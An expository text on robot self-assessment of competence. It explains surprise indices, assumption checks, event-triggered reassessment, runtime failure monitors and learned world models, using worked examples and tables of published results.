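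The index is the total probability, under the model, of all outcomes less probable than the observed one. Suppose the model gives the gang probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 of turning up at each of four junctions. If the gang turns up at the third, only the fourth was less probable, so the index is 0.05. If it turns up at the fourth, the index is 0, which indicates the greatest surprise.

This definition works poorly when outcomes are equally probable. If the gang is equally likely to take any of four roads, the index is 0 whichever one it takes, because no road is less probable than another. Including equally probable outcomes in the sum would give 1 instead, which makes more sense. Warren Weaver's surprise index, a different measure with the same name, avoids this problem. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, explains that it divides the sum of the squared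 probabilities of all outcomes by the probability of the observed one. Equally likely outcomes all score 1, and higher values mean more surprise.

For a Gaussian prediction, outcomes farther from the mean are less probable, so the index is the probability of a larger deviation in either direction. Suppose the model predicts that the truck will reach a junction in 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 1 minute.

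| Actual time | Distance from the mean | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0 | 1 |
| 11 minutes | 1 standard deviation | 0.32 |
| 12 minutes | 2 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| 13 minutes | 3 standard deviations | 0.003 |

An arrival after 8 minutes would also score 0.046. The index measures how well the model predicted the event, so a better outcome than expected can be as surprising as a worse one.

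Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, derived an exact formula for many Gaussian measurements at once. With y for the list of n measurements, μ for their predicted means and Σ for their covariance matrix, it first calculates a squared distance:

ε = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

If the model is correct, ε follows the chi-square distribution with n degrees of freedom. The index is the probability of a value larger than the one observed, so several modest errors together can make it very small. Two independent measurements that are each two standard deviations off give an index of 0.018, and ten give about 0.00002.

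If a continuous model is correct and has no ties, the index is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, like the p-value of a statistical test. An observation scores below 0.05 exactly when it belongs to the least probable 5 per cent of outcomes, so this happens 5 per cent of the time, and the same holds for any other level. A single low score is therefore weak evidence against a model. In 20 independent checks, a correct model has a 64 per cent chance of scoring below 0.05 at least once. This matters if a low score triggers a new self-assessment, as Conlon and colleagues proposed.

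### The index on a simulated spacecraft

Ratheesh and colleagues tested their formula on a simulated spacecraft in a halo orbit, a looping path in the Sun–Earth system. In the first test, the spacecraft followed its reference path exactly while the researchers varied the real sensor noise, running 100 simulations at each level. When the noise matched the model, the index averaged 0.5, as it should. The index fell towards 0 when the variance of the noise was 1.5 or 2 times the assumed value, and rose quickly to 1 when the variance was half or three-quarters of the assumed value.

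A model fits the world only if its scores are spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1. A score near 1 doesn't prove that the model is good. A truck whose model assumed wildly unpredictable traffic would never record a surprising journey time, and a display that showed 1 as a perfect fit would rate that model as perfect. An average of 0.5 isn't enough either, because a model that scored 0 half the time and 1 the other half would have the same average.

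In the second test, a policy learned by reinforcement learning steered the spacecraft, making 15 corrections per orbit from noisy measurements. The researchers ran it with the initial position uncertainty used in training, then with three and five times as much. In each case, the spacecraft kept to its path for more than two-thirds of the orbit, with an average index of about 0.5. The index fell when the spacecraft began to drift, which happened sooner with more initial uncertainty. The index therefore detected a failure already in progress, but an operator deciding whether to start the manoeuvre would need a forecast.

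Computing time limits the method. The Gaussian formula requires inverting a matrix that covers every measurement so far, so the researchers used only 100 points along each path, and they warn that the method may be impractical for long missions. For discrete data, an exact calculation has to consider every combination of readings, more than a million for 20 sensors with two possible readings each. Zagorecki and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation.

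A low index also doesn't show what caused it. *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (2013) recommends looking for a better model when model and data conflict, then comparing how probable each candidate makes the data. In the earlier example, a model that gave the gang a 60 per cent chance of approaching would make the log about 47 times as probable as the original did. But someone would first have to think of trying that figure. Researchers also disagree about how to respond to surprise. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), for instance, treats it as a sign of how much a system is learning and uses it to adjust what the system samples next.

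### Checking assumptions one by one

Assumption-alignment tracking looks for the cause directly. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) first list what each part of the robot's software assumes. In one study, the mapping program assumed that the camera image had little noise and that only the charger was red, and the path planner assumed that nothing but the robot moved.

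The designers then write a checker for each assumption, a small program that returns either true or false, or a number for how well the assumption holds. They add progress checkers, such as one that measures the robot's average speed so far, to catch problems that the listed assumptions don't cover. During a run, the software smooths the assumption scores over time and searches past runs for moments with similar scores. For each match, it divides the actual remaining time by the planner's estimate at that moment. It then uses these ratios to correct the planner's current forecast.

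Suppose the truck is 10 minutes into a run with a 40-minute limit, and its planner predicts that it needs 20 more. The five closest matches have ratios of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0, which give total times of 30, 32, 36, 42 and 50 minutes. Three of the five are within the limit, so with equal weights the predicted chance of success is 60 per cent. The actual method gives closer matches more weight.

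Cao and colleagues tried the method on three tasks:

| Task | Requirement | Training runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated robot drives to its charger | Arrive within 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the maze | 82 in two mazes, with varied camera and wheel faults | 82 in two other mazes |
| A simulated robot crosses a grid maze | Stay within limits on steps and collisions | 1,650, with at most one wrong assumption about the maze | 1,500, with two wrong assumptions |
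| A real Sawyer robot arm arranges nine blocks | Finish within 300 seconds | 30, of which 20 had altered camera settings | 30 with the same mix |

In the charger task, runs with more frequent violations took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. In all three tasks, the predictions separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allowed time. This separation came much earlier for the charger and the blocks, where a camera showed the whole scene, than in the grid maze, where the robot sensed only its immediate surroundings. The assumption checkers gave earlier warning than the progress checkers. These were favourable tests, however, because the researchers introduced the kinds of fault they had written checkers for.

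Sudden changes exposed weaknesses in the predictions. When the researchers damaged the simulated robot's wheels more severely than in any training run, it drove in circles. The checkers detected the violation at once, but the software kept predicting success for a long time because no past run resembled this one. In another trial, a person moved each block just before the Sawyer arm could grasp it. The checker that tests whether the world is stationary malfunctioned, so the predictor that used only assumption checkers also kept forecasting success. The progress checkers revealed the problem within 30 to 40 seconds. The arm did finish in time, but only because the person stopped interfering after a minute.

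### Is the list of assumptions too long?

These results help to judge the earlier objection from Israelsen and colleagues that there are too many assumptions to check and that assumptions may matter only in degree. The second part of the objection is weaker than it seems, because the checkers they describe as binary can return numbers, and the comparison with past runs estimates how much a violation matters.

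The first part is more convincing. For the charger task, the robot's decision software took about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment took more than 2,700. Cao and colleagues found that, 5 per cent of the way through the mission, the sensor checkers alone separated successes from failures well, which suggests that a short list can be enough. But they learned which checkers to keep by building the full set first. They also concede that listing every assumption may be impossible, especially for a designer who combines ready-made programs, and they rely on progress checkers to cover the gaps.

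This effort gives designers a possible diagnosis. A surprise index of 0.001 might lead a dispatcher to cancel a run. A failed check on camera brightness might do the same, but it also gives an engineer a place to start looking for the fault. Gautam and colleagues make the same argument for tracing failures to a mismatch between a model and the world. The diagnosis can still be wrong, because faults spread from one part of a robot to another. In the charger task, a noisy camera often made the wheels seem faulty.

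### Predicting success from recorded actions

Knowledge-based self-assessment also starts from a list of conditions, but uses it to predict how a task will go. The dancing Nao robot's script stored a single success probability for the whole dance. In *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022), the robot instead records how often each basic action achieves its intended effects when its preconditions hold, and how long the action takes. To assess a task, the robot simulates the steps in order using these figures.

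The simulation can show how a mistake causes a failure later in the task. If a container slips from the robot's gripper, the robot can still drive to the next table, and the task fails only when it tries to put the container down. The robot can also use its records to make a forecast for a task it has never attempted, if the plan is built from familiar actions. Assumption-alignment tracking needs past runs of the task itself. But the forecast relies on the old success rates still applying, so it doesn't test whether the model fits the world.

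Frasca and Scheutz tested a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, on a parts-handling challenge. It practised fetching each part 25 times and assembling a full set 25 times. They compared 15 simulated runs with 15 real ones for each of two tasks. For fetching a large gear, the simulation correctly predicted the success rate and the most likely point of failure. The predicted and actual completion times were also close, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.3 (0 means identical distributions, and there is no upper limit). For the longer assembly task, the divergence was 4.9, and the robot had a failure the simulation had not predicted, when its motion planner could not find a way to grasp the finished set.

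Fifteen runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate, since 12 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52 to 96 per cent. Frasca and Scheutz also acknowledge that the simulation cannot predict failures that depend on something outside the listed conditions. Because the robot ignores such details, it can reuse its record for the large gear after someone removes all the small ones, but it would also reuse that record after someone dimmed the lights.

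### Errors that the log cannot show

All these methods learn only from states the system has visited. If a truck has only driven on town streets, its log may fit its model perfectly but provides no evidence about the motorway. The truck's policy can also preserve errors in the model, because a truck that avoids a bridge wrongly rated as dangerous never collects the data that would correct the rating. Even on familiar roads, the log may not include rare events. A hazard that appears on 1 visit in 100 has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in 50 visits.

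A model's errors can stay hidden even in a long log if they depend on a variable the system never measures. Suppose a truck's model gives a 10 per cent chance of delay at every junction. The real chance is 2 per cent on dry nights and 34 per cent on wet ones, and one night in four is wet. Over many nights, the truck is delayed at 10 per cent of junctions, as predicted. But on a route with ten junctions, the chance of no delays is 82 per cent on a dry night and under 2 per cent on a wet one, while the model predicts 35 per cent for both. Comparing whole nights would eventually show that delays cluster, but without weather records, the truck could not trace them to the rain.

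## Reassessing competence while the task is running

If a bridge closes or the gang moves ten minutes into a run, the report made before departure is out of date, but the dispatcher's screen still reads "good confidence". Constantly repeating the whole assessment would keep the report current, but it takes too much computing. In a 2024 experiment by Conlon and colleagues, one outcome assessment took 46 seconds on average because it ran a detailed physics simulator ten times, so repeating it for every second of a one-minute drive would take 46 minutes. Comparing an observation with a stored prediction took only 0.003 seconds.

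Their algorithm, Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment (ET-GOA), uses this cheap comparison to decide when to run the expensive assessment.

### From a surprise to a new report

Before departure, the software simulates the task and stores the predicted distribution of the truck's state at each time step. It also reports an initial score from generalized outcome assessment, which compares ranked outcomes with the dispatcher's standard. During the run, it computes the surprise index for each of a few chosen variables. The index is near 0 when an observation is surprising, and the lowest index becomes the model-quality score. If this score falls below a threshold, δ, the software simulates the rest of the task from the truck's current state, replaces the stored predictions and sends a new report.

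Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the truck makes these observations twelve minutes into a run:

| Variable | Prediction | Standard deviation | Observation | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered | 8 km | 0.5 km | 7 km | 0.046 |
| Fuel left | 30 litres | 2 litres | 29 litres | 0.62 |
| Distance to the gang | 5 km | 2 km | 3 km | 0.32 |

The lowest index is 0.046, so the software reassesses. The new simulation may show that the truck still has plenty of time, or that the delay will bring it within the gang's reach.

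A new simulation corrects the truck's starting point, but it repeats any error that remains in the model. Conlon and colleagues' robot added each obstacle it detected to its simulator. If mud had slowed the robot and its sensors could not recognise mud, every new forecast would still have been based on its normal speed. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a robot agent that can repair its model more thoroughly. After each skill, the agent checks for the expected results, such as whether two glued blocks rise together. If it finds a mismatch, it can gather more information or edit the simulator's program.

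The new report also arrives late. A truck travelling at 50 km/h covers about 640 metres in 46 seconds, so the forecast describes a position the truck has already left. The experiments avoided this problem by not counting assessment time towards the robot's 60-second driving limit.

### Experiments in simulation and on a real robot

Conlon and colleagues first tested the method in 2023 on a simulated delivery task with craters and dust zones. The agent chose among three destinations by its confidence in reaching each one, and reassessed when the number of obstacles in view was surprising. Over 100 attempts, it made more deliveries than an agent that assessed itself only at the start if the obstacles changed during the run, and did equally well if they didn't. The reassessing agent's confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared, so the method can show an operator that a task has become easier.

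The 2024 experiments used a wheeled robot that followed fixed waypoints and could not steer around obstacles. The researchers ran each condition 20 times in simulation and 20 times on a real robot, and averaged the model-quality score over each run:

| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground, included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
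| Blocked path, missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The rough ground was the same whether or not the model included it, so the first two rows differ because of the model's contents, not the difficulty of the drive.

The researchers then compared seven thresholds from 0 to 1 on a simulated course with rough ground followed by a wall. Across 140 runs, higher thresholds were associated with lower error (r = −0.75) and a larger share of time spent on assessment (r = 0.86). Error is the difference from an assessment repeated at every time step with the same simulator. A threshold of 1 comes close to repeating the assessment at every step, so its error had to be small. The experiment measured how much accuracy the robot loses by reassessing less often, but not whether its confidence matched its actual chance of success.

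A demonstration with an operator used a threshold of 0.05, which lies between the two lowest values in the published comparison. In each of ten runs, someone put a cardboard box in the real robot's path. The robot stopped, reassessed and reported "very bad confidence". The operator steered it around the box and handed back control, and the robot reported "very good confidence" and finished the task. The "very bad" label shows that the software did not use the faulty scoring formula printed in the paper.

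The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but it is weak evidence that the reports help operators. The operator was the paper's first author, and there was no comparison with operating the robot without reports. A plain message that the path was blocked would probably have led to the same decision. A better test would include unexpected events that don't change the robot's chance of success, where a useful report would keep the operator from taking over.

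### How often a correct model triggers a reassessment

With a correct model, each surprise index has a chance of δ of falling below the threshold, so with k independent variables the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. For three variables and a threshold of 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent per check. With one check per second, a one-minute drive would produce these false alarms on average:

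| Threshold | Chance per check | False alarms per minute of driving | Computing time at 46 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | 1.8 | 1.4 minutes |
| 0.05 | 14% | 8.6 | 6.6 minutes |
| 0.1 | 27% | 16 | 12 minutes |
| 0.25 | 58% | 35 | 27 minutes |

These alarms would tend to cluster, because a truck that is ahead of schedule at one check is usually still ahead at the next.

The lowest of three such indices should average 0.25, but the simulated robot with an accurate model averaged 0.88, probably because the software predicted much more variation in the robot's position than there was. In the threshold experiment, Conlon and colleagues set a minimum standard deviation of 1 metre so that an overconfident simulator could not predict a single exact position. With that minimum, a score of 0.88 corresponds to a largest error of about 15 centimetres, which is plausible for a robot following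 fixed waypoints.

The paper mentions the floor only for the threshold experiment, so it may not have applied to the runs that averaged 0.88. The low scores are also harder to explain. If the robot scored 0.88 until it met the wall, it could average 0.08 only if at least 91 per cent of the checks came afterwards. This is possible if the robot stood at the wall for a long time while the checks continued.

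A floor of 1 metre nearly eliminates false alarms in a robot this accurate, but it delays real alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, the robot must be 1.96 metres from its predicted position to trigger a reassessment, and the test area was only 4 metres wide. Height, one of the three monitored variables, could trigger a reassessment only if the robot rose or fell by almost 2 metres. The threshold then works as a distance limit and no longer gives the false-alarm rate, so a designer cannot use 0.05 on another robot and expect the same behaviour.

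### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

Even a low false-alarm rate per check adds up over a long run. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) describes monitors that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Each monitor starts with a score of 1. Before each observation, it assigns a multiplier to every possible result, chosen so that the average multiplier is at most 1 if the model is correct. It then multiplies the score by the multiplier for the result that occurs. If the alarm is set to go off when the score reaches 20, a correct model has at most a 5 per cent chance of triggering it, however long the run lasts.

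In the earlier example, the truck's model gave the gang a 30 per cent chance of approaching at each step. The monitor could multiply its score by 2 when the gang approaches and by 4/7 when it does not, since 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 1. After 12 approaches in 20 steps, the score is 2¹² × (4/7)⁸, or about 47, so the monitor would have raised an alarm by then. The same multipliers would never detect a gang that approached less often than predicted, because the score would shrink.

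A model learned from limited data is never exactly right, so a monitor with enough observations would probably reject it. Kurečka and colleagues therefore use a model that gives a range, such as a 65 to 85 per cent chance that a move succeeds, and their monitor counts only evidence against the whole range. Their method of choosing multipliers generally detected errors sooner than earlier monitors in tests across 23 environments. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses the same principle and gives the example of a robot that ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted. Such a monitor could replace the surprise index as the trigger in ET-GOA, although the software would have to restart the score whenever it updated its model.

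### Choosing variables, thresholds and alerts

A designer should monitor variables that change before a problem occurs. The 2023 agent counted obstacles in view, so it could reassess before it reached them. A robot that monitors only its position can't detect a problem until it has fallen behind or left its path. Monitoring variables that cannot affect the outcome adds false alarms, but the robot will miss real problems if a relevant variable is left out. Some changes, such as a new deadline from the dispatcher, never appear in the sensor data, so the software should reassess after those too.

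Taking the lowest of several indices means that any one variable can raise the alarm. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compared this kind of rule with a stricter one. They monitored how unfamiliar a robot's camera images were and how uncertain its next actions were, and averaged the results over five tasks:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Time of alarm, as a share of the time limit |
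|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Varies during the run | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either score is high | Varies during the run | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

The "either" rule was almost useless with the varying threshold because it flagged nearly every run. Römer and colleagues still recommend the rule with the constant threshold when a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

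They set their thresholds from successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Designers can do the same for ET-GOA by driving the robot in conditions that its model describes well and recording the lowest scores. But ten runs are too few for a strict threshold, because a new run under the same conditions has a 1 in 11 chance of being more surprising than all ten.

Requiring a surprise to persist also reduces false alarms. Römer and colleagues added up scores over a short window. This flagged far fewer successful runs than judging each moment separately, and it delayed detection only slightly. The system in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm only after the score exceeds the threshold for three consecutive camera frames. The alarm includes an explanation that an operator can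 act on more easily than a low score, for example that the robot decided to close its gripper before it was near the bowl.

The right threshold also depends on how much a delay matters. Conlon and colleagues suggest a more sensitive threshold for a Mars rover than for a food-delivery robot, which would lose time to needless reassessments. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that too many alerts can make a monitor fail, and recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, the response, its deadline and who is responsible. ET-GOA sends a report after every reassessment, even if nothing has changed. The truck could instead reassess silently and alert the dispatcher only when its chance of success crosses the 75 per cent break-even point, since only then might the decision change.

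### Robot vitals

A robot can also monitor signs of trouble without simulating the rest of its task. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, borrowed the idea from hospitals, where staff use vital signs such as pulse and temperature to decide which patients need attention first. Their five robot vitals are progress towards the goal, vertical jolts, disagreement between position estimates, speed and laser-scanner noise. A curve fitted by hand converts each vital into a "probability of suffering". For the speed vital, this probability is about 10 per cent after the robot has stood still for one second and 98 per cent after five seconds. The software combines the five probabilities into a single health score.

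Average health fell as runs took longer, with a rank correlation of −0.93 in simulation and −0.77 on a real robot. Part of this correlation follows from how health is scored, because moving slowly or making little progress lowers the score and also lengthens the run. The correlation also uses health averaged over the whole run, so it does not show that a low score early on predicts a later failure. Conlon and colleagues point out that vitals show degradation but do not predict whether it will affect the outcome. For example, a truck slowed by rough ground may still have ample time to finish.

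The printed health formula can also make the robot in the worst condition look the healthiest. It adds up P × log P over time, where P is the combined probability of suffering. With natural logarithms, a robot scores −0.15 per time step when P is 5 per cent, −0.37 when it is 37 per cent and −0.05 when it is 95 per cent. Braun, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Model Predictive Degree of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots Using Robot Vitals* by using 1 − P in their derivation. They predicted health five seconds ahead and shifted control to the operator or the robot, whichever would keep it higher. They tested this only in simulation, with a simulated operator.

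Vitals take little computation and need no model of the task. They can help an operator who supervises many robots decide which to look at first, as Ramesh and colleagues suggest. A poor vital could be another trigger for a full reassessment.

### Confidence monitors

Confidence monitors start from a formal proof that the system is safe under certain assumptions, and estimate during the run how likely those assumptions are to hold. According to *CUBICS* (2026), run-time monitors typically report only whether a constraint has been violated, so a probability gives the operator more information.

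Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the example of an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The proof depends on assumptions, including that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that its obstacle detector misses no obstacles. Some assumptions matter only at certain times. For instance, once the detector has found an obstacle, the assumption about missed obstacles no longer matters, and leaving it out prevents a needless drop in confidence.

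Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, tested ways to combine the estimates. The simplest is to multiply them, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 in two assumptions give 0.72 for both. They compared the stated confidence with how often the system was actually safe:

| Monitor | Average error, simulated car | Average error, underwater vehicle |
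|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second assumption only | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.107 |

Multiplying roughly halved the error for the car, but for the underwater vehicle it barely improved on the better single monitor. It also relies on the assumptions failing independently, and murky water, for example, could affect several at once.

When an assumption breaks, the proof no longer applies, but the vehicle may still be safe. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore treat the combined confidence as a lower bound on the chance of safety, provided the individual monitors are accurate. An operator who read a low value as a forecast of failure would abort too many missions. ET-GOA estimates the chance of success more directly, but its estimate depends on a simulator, and the surprise is a reason to doubt that simulator.

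Designers can make a confidence monitor more cautious by accepting less accuracy. For the underwater vehicle, the product overstated the chance of safety by up to 18 percentage points in some confidence ranges. Squaring the product removed the overstatement on average but more than doubled the average error, from 0.107 to 0.239.

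## Computing self-confidence when the world model is learned

The methods described so far mostly use a task model that engineers wrote by hand. For many machines, writing such a model takes too long or the result is too crude. Engineers can instead record what happens when the machine acts, and train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. The software then simulates the task with this network, so the competence report depends on what the recordings covered.

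### Two kinds of uncertainty

A forecast's uncertainty is aleatoric when it comes from chance in the world, such as gusts of wind or the gang's unpredictable turns, and more data cannot remove it. It is epistemic when it comes from a lack of data. If a truck's recordings all come from dry roads, forecasts of how it will drive on ice have a lot of epistemic uncertainty, which practice on ice would reduce.

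The usual way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks on the same data and compare their forecasts. Suppose five networks forecast whether a delivery will succeed. If each gives an 80 per cent chance of success, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If four give 100 per cent and one gives zero, the average is still 80 per cent, but the uncertainty is epistemic. A short trial run might resolve the difference between the forecasts, but it would not reduce a risk that all five networks predict.

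*Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2022) measured both kinds of uncertainty in bits of entropy. Its example was a simulated robot arm with 30 seconds to push a ball to a target.

| Condition | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise, familiar states | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Random noise in the arm's actions | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
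| States outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

Epistemic uncertainty was correctly highest for the unfamiliar states, yet the forecast chance of success there was higher than for the noisy arm. Acharya and colleagues did not compare the forecasts with actual results, so the 84.3 per cent forecast for unfamiliar states may have been about right. But an operator who saw only that number would not know that the network had no data on such states. A report from a learned model should therefore show epistemic uncertainty beside the chance of success.

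Errors also build up over a long simulated run. Suppose chance moves the truck about 1 metre off its predicted position at each of 100 steps. If these shifts are independent, they partly cancel and typically total about 10 metres. But if the network overestimates every step by half a metre, the total error is 50 metres. The network also uses each prediction as input for the next, so an early error can take the simulation into states that the training data didn't cover.

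### Forecasts from a learned model

*Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models* describes the full procedure. The researchers first record an agent taking random actions, then use the recordings to train a recurrent variational autoencoder, a network that retains information from earlier steps and uses random draws to generate varied predictions. To assess a task, the software gives this network only the starting state. A planner picks an action, the network generates the next state, and the two alternate until the task ends. Repeating this many times gives the distribution that outcome assessment compares with the user's standard. The software can also use the distribution to report a confidence level for a specific outcome. For one starting position of the ball-pushing arm, it reported "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds".

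Because the training actions are random, the same network can forecast the results of any policy. But a skilled policy may reach states that random actions rarely reach, so the network has little data about those states.

The researchers used the Brier score to compare forecasts with results on two simulated tasks. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a system that always states 50 per cent scores 0.25.

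| Task | Recurrent autoencoder | Gaussian network without memory | Network that makes a single forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.145 | 0.218 | 0.312 |
| Pushing the ball | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.162 |

The network in the last column can only forecast certain success or certain failure, so its score is the share of forecasts it got wrong, about 16 per cent for the ball. The autoencoder's probabilities also came closest to the observed success rates, but its score of 0.088 is hard to judge without knowing the arm's overall success rate. If the arm succeeded on 90 per cent of tasks, forecasting 90 per cent every time would score 0.09.

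This network captured only aleatoric uncertainty. A network trained on too little data may also treat its own ignorance as noise in the world, and adding an ensemble would then count the same uncertainty twice. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, tried to prevent this by training the ensemble first. They then trained an autoencoder on the differences between each real run and the forecast of a randomly chosen ensemble member. The separation is not clean, because those differences include the member's own mistakes as well as chance. The forecasts were still the best of the three methods they tested, with 250 scenarios per task:

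| Task and training data | Ensemble plus autoencoder | Autoencoder alone | Gaussian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, ample data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Ball, a tenth of the data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Aircraft, ample data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Aircraft, limited data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

With limited data, even the best aircraft forecasts were only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50 per cent. The autoencoder alone follows the 2022 design, which scored 0.119 on a noisy version of the ball task, but here it did worse than the constant forecast. The two studies defined success differently, so a good score on one version of a task is weak evidence of how well a method will do on another.

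### An aircraft with six targets

*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (2025) applied generalized outcome assessment to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft with a 2.6-metre wingspan. The aircraft had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could. Its network had learned from 40,000 one-minute flights with random actions. At every step, the planner used the network to compare sequences of actions and carried out the first action of the best sequence.

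The software assessed three outcomes, using 25 simulated flights in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second:

| Outcome | Calm: mean (standard deviation) | Wind: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to the first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

An operator who asked for at least three targets would get "very good" confidence in calm air and an even chance in the wind. For four targets, confidence would be "very bad" in both conditions. For at least 40 per cent of the battery left, it would be "very good" in calm air and "very bad" in the wind. These battery labels sound more certain than the underlying probabilities, which would be about 70 per cent in calm air and 29 per cent in the wind if the battery levels followed a bell curve.

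The study shows that the reports change sensibly with wind, but it does not measure their accuracy, because the researchers did not compare them with separate flights. It is also a weak test of learned forecasts, because the learned network chose the actions but the physics simulator Gazebo computed their results in the 25 flights. The samples are also small. Even if all 25 calm flights reached three targets, the true rate could be as low as 86 per cent.

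Generating one set of flights took 46.7 seconds, while analysing them took less than a thousandth of a second. A reassessment in the air would take most of a one-minute mission, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and wait. The researchers name this delay and the lack of tests with human supervisors as main obstacles to using the method on real aircraft.

### Conformal prediction of total reward

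Guyer and Dietterich's method estimates the probability that the total reward will end inside a target range. It avoids the build-up of errors by training a separate model for each time step to forecast the final total directly from the current state, without simulating the steps in between. The method needs many completed runs of the policy it assesses, and a new policy would need new runs. Guyer and Dietterich used 10,000 runs per task: 2,500 to train the forecasts, 2,500 to correct them and 5,000 to test them.

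The correction is a form of conformal prediction that ranks runs by where each result fell within its own forecast. If a new run is exchangeable with 99 calibration runs, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking lowest, however poor the forecasts are. The software corrects the probability of finishing below each end of the target range, then subtracts the smaller from the larger to get the probability of finishing inside the range.

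That guarantee is an average over runs. Suppose the truck meets its target on 95 per cent of dry nights and 50 per cent of wet ones, and one calibration night in five was wet. Without weather data, the software would report about 86 per cent every night, which is correct on average but far too high on wet nights. If four nights in five are wet during the rainy season, the true average drops to 59 per cent, but the software still reports 86. More calibration runs from the dry season would not correct this. The guarantee also applies to each time step separately, so it does not limit the chance of a false alert at some point during a run.

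*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) drops the assumption of exchangeability by adjusting the system's behaviour as results come in. For example, a robot in a crowd can change how much weight its planner gives to avoiding people, so that its average loss stays within a limit for any sequence of events. This method suits a system that gets frequent feedback, but it does not give an operator the probability that a particular run will succeed.

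### Which factors carry over

Outcome assessment is the easiest method to adapt to a learned world model because it needs only a set of simulated results, which Conlon and colleagues note can come from a black-box neural network. The surprise index also works if the network predicts a distribution rather than a single value. Disagreement within an ensemble gives a further check on the model before departure. Assessing past performance requires no world model, but retraining changes the policy, so older runs become weaker evidence.

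Engineers often tune a learning system's rewards heavily, which makes intent alignment harder. This is partly why the 2025 aircraft study scored outcomes such as battery level.

The solver quality measure suffers most when the model is learned. Israelsen and colleagues compare the solver with a trusted one, which makes sense if the model is roughly right. With a learned model, a more thorough planner may just find more of the model's mistakes. Suppose every route is really worth 0 points, but the model's estimates are off by independent random errors of about 10 points. The best of 100 routes will then appear to be worth about 25 points, and the best of 10,000 about 39. The planner that searched more would get the higher score although its route is no better. A fair comparison would need real runs or a second, more accurate model, and a designer who had that model would probably use it for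 planning.

### Robot policies that predict their own success

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. They typically have no separate planner or simulator, so researchers cannot measure solver quality and instead look for signs of success inside the network.

A robot's chance of success can be estimated from the probability that its network gives to its chosen movements. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) averaged these probabilities before the robot moved and used the result as the estimate. They tested four models on simulated household tasks, with 500 trials for each set of ten tasks. Averaging the estimate over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut the calibration error of one model, OpenVLA, by up to about 40 per cent. Forecasts made during a task improved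 until about halfway through, then levelled off or got worse. The network can still give its next movement a high probability after the robot has knocked over a bottle, because the probability measures certainty about the action and only indirectly about the outcome.

*SAFE* (2025) reports a less favourable result for the same kind of signal. It measures how often a failed run gets a higher failure score than a successful one, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. On unseen tasks, scores based on OpenVLA's movement probabilities reached only 50 to 54 per cent. A small network trained on OpenVLA's internal features, using successful and failed runs, reached 72 to 73 per cent.

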